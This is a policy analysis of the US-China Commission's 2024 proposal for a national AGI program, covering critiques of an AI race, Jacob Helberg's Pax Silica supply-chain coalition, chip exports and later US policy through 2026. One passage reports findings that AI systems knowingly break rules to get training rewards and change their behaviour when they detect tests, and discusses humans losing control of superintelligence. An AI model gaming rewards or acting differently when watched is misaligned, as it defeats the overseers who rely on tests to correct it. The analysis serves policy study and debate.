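"Superintelligence Strategy" made a reasonable case that clear warnings and inspections would be better than an unregulated race, but it did not show that deterrence would be stable. This weakness does little to support the Commission's plan. If rivals are likely to attempt sabotage but unlikely to carry it out cleanly, an openly declared project risks escalation without reliable deterrence.

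### Doubts about the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned whether winning the race would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which the other two papers mostly took for granted. A very advanced AI system might give one country dominance over rivals with today's systems, but not over rivals only slightly behind. To get far enough ahead, the leader would have to prevent theft. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level means protection against the most capable states.

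Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accepted that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that a small lead would become a huge one. But they argued that people are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, in which case no country would have the advantage.

AI safety researchers also challenged the idea that a race would help safety by giving them advanced models to study. They agreed that this was partly true, but argued that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. They added that safety tests lose much of their value if nobody can stop when a test finds a problem, and that laws, treaties and public debate take time, however good the models are.

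Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then changed the prisoner's dilemma in two steps. First, they lowered each side's payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race is so dangerous. Next, they lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because winning may not bring dominance. They concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy.

This is correct only in a narrow sense. At that point racing never does worse than holding back, and does better if the other side races, so a cautious government would still race. Only their last change, raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, produces a trust dilemma. They justified this change by the benefits of cooperation and, less confidently, of deterrence, but said that judging how likely the necessary cooperation was fell outside their paper's scope. With their final numbers, the United States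 would hold back only if it thought the chance of China doing the same was greater than one in three, compared with one in nine in the earlier example.

The safety researchers did not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They thought this scenario unrealistic because a country's own decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. They also doubted that a race had begun by July 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

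### The case for a government project

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, went further than the Commission. It called for several "moonshot" programs at once, on the grounds that AGI was not purely a matter of hardware and the country could afford more than one attempt. One program would have built a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general. Schmidt founded and chairs this think tank, but two months later he put his name to the much more cautious advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

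The memo offered better evidence about China than the Commission had, naming two Beijing research institutes that openly aimed to build AGI. It also addressed security, which the Commission had left out, with mandatory cybersecurity standards and protection for the models themselves. But it did not discuss how people would keep an AGI system under control. It proposed developing options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems, which suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues were right to expect governments to plan for sabotage.

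When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken had said he would rather the American government have AGI than the Chinese government. In the same interview, Schriver was more worried that the United States would be "asleep at the switch" as China surged ahead. Kuiken's preference is easy to share if the only question is who will control AGI, but it does not address the worry that nobody would control it, or that American democracy might not survive such a concentration of power.

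Other researchers asked how to make a government project safer if one went ahead. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven safeguards for a project under direct government control, a more centralized arrangement than the Commission had asked for. She took no position on whether a project should go ahead. Under her proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models. Both engineers and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a case for safety before moving to each new stage.

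Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted a channel for urgent warnings, based on a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These proposals would fill many of the gaps in the Commission's text, but they are hard to reconcile with a race. Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that the United States should stop authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world. But she wanted the project's leaders to remain free to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they could not do it safely. A program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI would make that decision very hard, especially if its leaders believed China was close behind.

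### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, wanted a national AGI program but rejected the Manhattan Project as its model. They preferred the Apollo program, which was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. Their program would fund AI education, safety research, new energy supplies and applications in areas such as health care.

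They estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or $100 billion today. Kuiken's later estimate for the AGI program was far smaller.

Some AI safety researchers argued that a secret military AGI program might make people suspicious of AI. They blamed much of the public's fear of nuclear power on its association with weapons, although the industry had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They also thought the United States could lose a contest that depended on building power plants and data centers, since China was adding generating capacity five times as fast.

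Above all, Chessen and Martell denied that AGI would be a "wonder weapon". They expected it to be more like electricity, which benefits the countries that use it most widely. If so, a race to build it first makes little sense. But they may have overestimated how much the Apollo model would help relations with China. Apollo was itself a race against the Soviet Union, and Chinese officials might not find a $100 billion American program reassuring just because civilians ran it.

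### Which objections need a decisive advantage

The arguments about preventive war and sabotage depend on AGI giving a decisive strategic advantage, or at least on rivals believing that it will. So does at least the strongest version of the fear that whoever controls the system could overthrow American democracy. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma rests largely on these dangers, so it also depends on this assumption.

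The other objections do not depend on AGI giving the winner a decisive advantage. Hurried developers could lose control of a dangerous system even if it could not defeat every army. A race would also leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and possibly push China into racing. Chessen and Martell's argument for spreading AI widely is stronger if no decisive advantage exists.

Together these objections create a dilemma for supporters of a race. If AGI gives a decisive advantage, trying to get it first is extremely dangerous, and if it doesn't, being first is worth much less. A position in between is that AGI might bring a large military and economic benefit that is worth paying for but not worth a war to either side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly excluded this view from their definition of racing, and Katzke and Futerman accepted that a country could seek a general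 lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Most of their criticism would not apply to a modest program of contracts and research, but the Commission's supporters could not defend such a program by warning of a "perpetual" disadvantage.

### The argument in 2026

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restated the case against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They cited the Commission's recommendation as part of a growing American belief that a race was already underway. The three risks are that the United States could lose, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether.

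Rendall and colleagues were less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman. They thought leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it was hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they also thought a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

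They had more evidence about loss of control than the earlier papers did. They cited incident reports from that summer as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards used to train them. Leading models could also often detect when they were being tested, and sometimes changed their behavior in response. This makes the methods for keeping a superintelligence under control look less reliable, though it does not prove that one would escape.

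They also noted that AI coding agents already played a crucial role in building new AI systems. This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's case for treating fully autonomous AI research as a line that no country should cross. If AI takes over the work gradually, a rival may not be able to tell when a country has crossed it.

Rendall and colleagues doubted that limits on AI development could last, because better algorithms would probably eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research that countries could share. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns even without a treaty.

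They also concluded that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which agrees with most of the evidence on Chinese government policy. Their claim that "only Washington" was promoting the idea of a race is harder to accept, because the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. They did have reason to doubt that the United States was racing consistently, because its government had allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

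## Helberg at the State Department and the fate of the proposal

On December 10, 2024, three weeks after the Commission released its report, President-elect Trump announced that he would nominate Helberg as Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment. Trump wanted him to promote economic security and "American technological dominance abroad".

The Under Secretary handles the State Department's work on trade, investment, energy and supply chains, which has little to do with building AI. Congress controls the money that an AGI program would have needed, and only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating, the highest priority level for defense orders. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. To carry out the AGI recommendation from his new post, Helberg would have had to persuade other officials to do most of it.

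### The Senate hearing and confirmation

At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on June 10, 2025, Helberg (2025), in *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg*, told the senators that countries using AI were "economically leaping ahead" of the rest, and that rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. He had told Reuters almost the same thing when he defended the AGI recommendation, but this time he drew a different conclusion, promising to build a secure technology supply chain around "flagship projects", steer foreign investment into American factories, mines and energy, and open foreign markets to American companies.

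Helberg's prepared statement mentioned his work on the Commission once, as an example of cooperation between the parties. It did not mention AGI or the Commission's recommendation on it, but the statement does not cover the questions senators asked him afterwards. The omission is only weak evidence that he had lost interest, because nominees usually keep to the president's agenda and Trump had not adopted the program.

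The Senate confirmed Helberg and 106 other nominees in a single 51–47 vote on October 7, 2025. Republicans had changed the rules the month before so that they could confirm nominees in groups, so the result is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. He took office later in October.

Helberg's job goes by two titles. The Senate considered him for the older, longer one, but by January 2026 he was using "Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs", which the Revolving Door Project's profile also gives. The older title still appears in the press, as in webindia123's *US Under Secy Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026), from that December. Helberg has described the change as a return to the office's origins in the early days of the Marshall Plan, when its purpose was economic strategy.

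### How Pax Silica works

Helberg's main project in office is Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition on AI supply chains. He launched it on December 12, 2025, by signing a declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. He explained the plan the following month at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The transcript, *Pax Silica* (2026), is the fullest account of his thinking since he took office.

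Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India soon followed. By July the coalition had 22 members besides the United States, plus the European Union, according to *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (Seth, 2026), an interview with Helberg in the South China Morning Post. The EU's decision to join was a change from January, when Helberg had said that the EU and the United States "really don't see eye to eye" on AI and software, although he thought they could agree about supply chains.

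The coalition exists because no country makes advanced chips alone. The minerals may come from Africa, the refining may happen in Korea, and the American company that designs the chip often does not know who its suppliers' suppliers are. Helberg said the group had roughly 76 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. That figure probably includes Taiwan, which was taking part at the time but had not signed.

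Members are supposed to agree on which technologies are sensitive and what counts as critical infrastructure, so that, in Helberg's example, a partner does not let a foreign military buy its largest port. They are also supposed to work out common policies on how to respond when a country floods the market with cheap minerals to ruin its competitors, and on how far each member should depend on a single supplier. In January, Helberg still described most of this as conversations the members needed to have. He said he would "trust but verify", with strict standards for partners, but he did not say what those standards were.

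The more concrete part of Pax Silica consists of projects in energy, minerals, chipmaking and logistics. These usually begin as pilots between two or a few countries, and Helberg planned to extend the successful ones to the whole group. In the spring of 2026 the United States and the Philippines agreed to explore a 4,000-acre industrial park. Critics suggested that the arrangement could erode Philippine jurisdiction over the site, and Helberg responded in an interview with Seth (*Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, 2026).

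Private investors are meant to supply most of the money. Helberg and Jeremy Lewin, the State Department official in charge of foreign assistance, explained how this would work at a meeting that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*. Governments first negotiate market access and remove regulatory obstacles. Public money can then pay for early work such as preparing a site, which makes a mine or factory cheaper for the company that will own it. Lewin argued that even a billion or two of government money was very little compared with what American capital markets could provide.

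The public share has been small so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund. It also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo shipments, starting in Panama. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had provided or the department had spent, or confirm that anyone had won the Panama award. The federal listing for the Panama project gave its total funding as $0, which may be only a clerical discrepancy.

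On November 15, 2026, Helberg brought ten member countries together in San Francisco, where they signed another declaration. They proposed five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to technology security. But as Bureaucracy Times noted, the declaration leaves open how the members will carry out their commitments. After a year, Pax Silica had attracted many members, but there was much less evidence that it had led to new mines, factories or chips.

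### How this differs from an AGI program

When asked at the Hudson Institute which tools the government would use, Helberg called the private sector America's "biggest weapon" and said of supply chain projects that "we don't believe in these various projects being government run." He gave NASA as an example. He thought it had served its purpose, but private companies such as SpaceX now launch most satellites. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he contrasted his approach with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law through which the Biden administration directly subsidized chip factories.

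These remarks are consistent with Helberg's vote for the AGI recommendation. The Commission had proposed to pay private companies through contracts and never asked for a government laboratory, so he could support such contracts and still oppose government-run supply chains.

The larger difference is that the government would have been a major customer under the AGI recommendation, whereas under Pax Silica it spends a little to encourage others to invest. The planned $250 million fund is one-fortieth of Kuiken's lowest estimate for the AGI program.

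Pax Silica is also aimed at the foreign factories and refineries that a DX rating cannot reach. However, it relies on agreement, so a member can stop cooperating.

Helberg still talks about a race. At the Hudson Institute, he said America would win it by producing the best technology, getting the most countries to use it, and securing its supply chains. None of these goals requires AGI. They are closer to Chessen and Martell's view that a country benefits from AI by spreading it widely than to Kuiken's warning about whoever reaches AGI first.

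The wider administration has also spent public money on industry. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. A year later Trump announced $3 billion for mining and for training miners, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented Pax Silica as central to that effort, as ANI reported in *Rubio Hails Helberg's Pax Silica as Key to $3B US Mining Push* (2026). Since the administration was willing to spend this way, it could have paid for an AGI program if it had wanted one.

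### Chip exports and access to American models

In its 2024 report, which Helberg approved, the Commission called for stronger export controls. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the U.S. government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there, though it was not the company's best.

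At the Hudson Institute, Helberg acknowledged that selling technology abroad gains market share but gives more people a chance to copy or misuse it. He favored selling, since "having exquisite technology that no one uses" would not win the race. He compared the choice to an app store, which attracts customers by having the most apps. He also said that the national security concerns about high-end technology had not changed and that the government was looking for better ways to prevent leaks.

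This is a good argument for selling chips to Japan or the Emirates, but a weaker one for selling them to China, where the buyers are the competitors. Someone could still argue that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. But the benefit of the chips might outlast that dependence, and the Commission in 2024 was not willing to take that risk.

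The issue remained unsettled two years after the report. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds wrote that the United States had to choose between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls firmly, though they thought something in between was more likely.

The government restricted access to American AI much more suddenly in June 2026. Citing national security but giving no details, the Commerce Department stopped foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned three weeks later. Helberg defended the curbs to Seth that July. He said the aim was to prevent cyberattacks on essential services in the United States and allied countries, and that the administration had worked out how to release the technology safely.

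Two years earlier he had told Forbes that existing laws governed AI well enough. He may see no contradiction, because a temporary security measure is different from the permanent rules he opposed. The curbs are harder to reconcile with his export policy. In January he had said he wanted "everyone on the American stack", meaning American chips, models and software. But a foreign company that builds on an American model, even one in an allied country, now knows that Washington can cut it off without notice.

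The State Department also pressed other countries to take sides. On June 25, 2026, it announced new Pax Silica initiatives at the US Institute of Peace, where Helberg promoted a shared international commitment on AI (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Thirty-five countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" that month. By August, the department had prepared a letter telling them they must choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

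Helberg had sounded more relaxed in January. Asked about partners that had also done business with China, he said that with a purity test "you would quickly run out of friends". He was willing to work on minerals with countries that had good relations with Beijing, because minerals were less sensitive than chipmaking, and he insisted that Pax Silica was "not a China strategy". The letter came from his department and concerned his main initiative, but it is not known whether he wrote it or how firmly the department would hold countries to the choice.

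### What Congress did with the proposal

There is no sign that Congress has funded the AGI program or given any agency the special contracting authority that the Commission requested. There is also no public record of a DX rating for AI chips, servers or data centers as a class.

Congress did take up AGI in a smaller way. The defense policy law for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, and what rival countries are doing, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The Commission had recommended its program without a similar investigation. The committee's mandate suggests that legislators took the possibility of AGI seriously without accepting that the country should race to build it.

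### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and Trump presented it at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Helberg, who was still waiting for a Senate vote, says he co-hosted the event with David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. Co-hosting it does not show that he helped write the plan.

The plan opened by describing a race for global dominance in AI and proposed more than 90 actions, several of which overlapped with what the commissioners wanted. It called for more electricity, tighter enforcement of chip controls and, as Helberg had suggested to Reuters, faster permits for data centers. It also directed the Pentagon to arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This was the plan's closest equivalent to the proposed DX rating, but it would apply only in an emergency and would serve the military's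 needs, whereas the Commission wanted permanent priority for building AGI.

The plan did not mention AGI or propose a federal program to acquire it. It did cover some of what the Commission had left out, including research into how AI systems work and how to control them, tests of leading models for national security risks, and help for companies in protecting their technology from theft.

Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, launched the Genesis Mission and described an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Commission had made the same comparison, but its use in the order does not show the Commission's influence, because the comparison was common by then. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling the AI race a second Manhattan Project since early that year.

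The mission has a different purpose. Trump directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, then use the platform to train AI models for science and build agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one of them.

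The Genesis Mission has a lead agency, deadlines and a result that people can check, all of which the AGI recommendation lacked. It also resembles the Manhattan Project in that the Energy Department inherited the national laboratories that grew out of that project. But its goal is to speed up science with AI, and it could succeed completely without anyone building AGI. It also depends on money from Congress, because Trump could not fund it by executive order.

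### The Commission's later reports

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did not keep the AGI program at the top of its list of recommendations in its *2025 Report to Congress*. The report contained 28 recommendations, including ten key ones, and all twelve members again approved it. Helberg had left the Commission, but Kuiken was still a commissioner and Schriver had become vice chair.

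The first recommendation that year was for a single federal body to handle economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Economic statecraft covers tools such as export controls and sanctions, so the new priority was closer to Helberg's work at the State Department than to the program he had defended. None of the year's six hearings was about AI. The commissioners visited companies and universities in southern California to study quantum technology, and they asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. They kept the idea of a national technology race but named the uses in which the United States should lead, which made the new goal much easier to judge than the goal of acquiring AGI.

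The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, 2026, covers AI again, with a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of it, from chips to finished models. By then Schriver and Kuiken, the two members who had argued most for the AGI program, were the Commission's chair and vice chair.

Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes several of the 30 recommendations. The commissioners wanted Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, to undergo independent security reviews before being used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity away from American needs. The summary mentions no AGI program, but it does not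 cover every recommendation.

Like the DX rating, the proposed certificate would put American AI ahead of other customers when chips are scarce. The 2024 DX proposal would have favored a federal program over everyone else, while the 2026 certificate would only favor American buyers over Chinese ones. The certificate is also based on the assumption that some advanced chips will go to China, which would have been surprising from the Commission two years earlier.

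### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026), an Associated Press story. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump had begun using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, though the force's name sounds like the program the Commission wanted.

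Trump gave the task force no budget for building AI and no target like AGI. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the day after he announced it that he had not said what powers it would have. The announcement came a week after AI executives visited the White House and, by Trump's account, signed a voluntary agreement under which the industry would largely police itself. The task force shares the Commission's aim of keeping America ahead, and it could in theory grow into something larger, since its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael.

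Helberg was not among the members Trump named. Two months later he was still working on supply chains and planned to visit India from December 5 to 7 to discuss chips, AI and critical minerals, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026).
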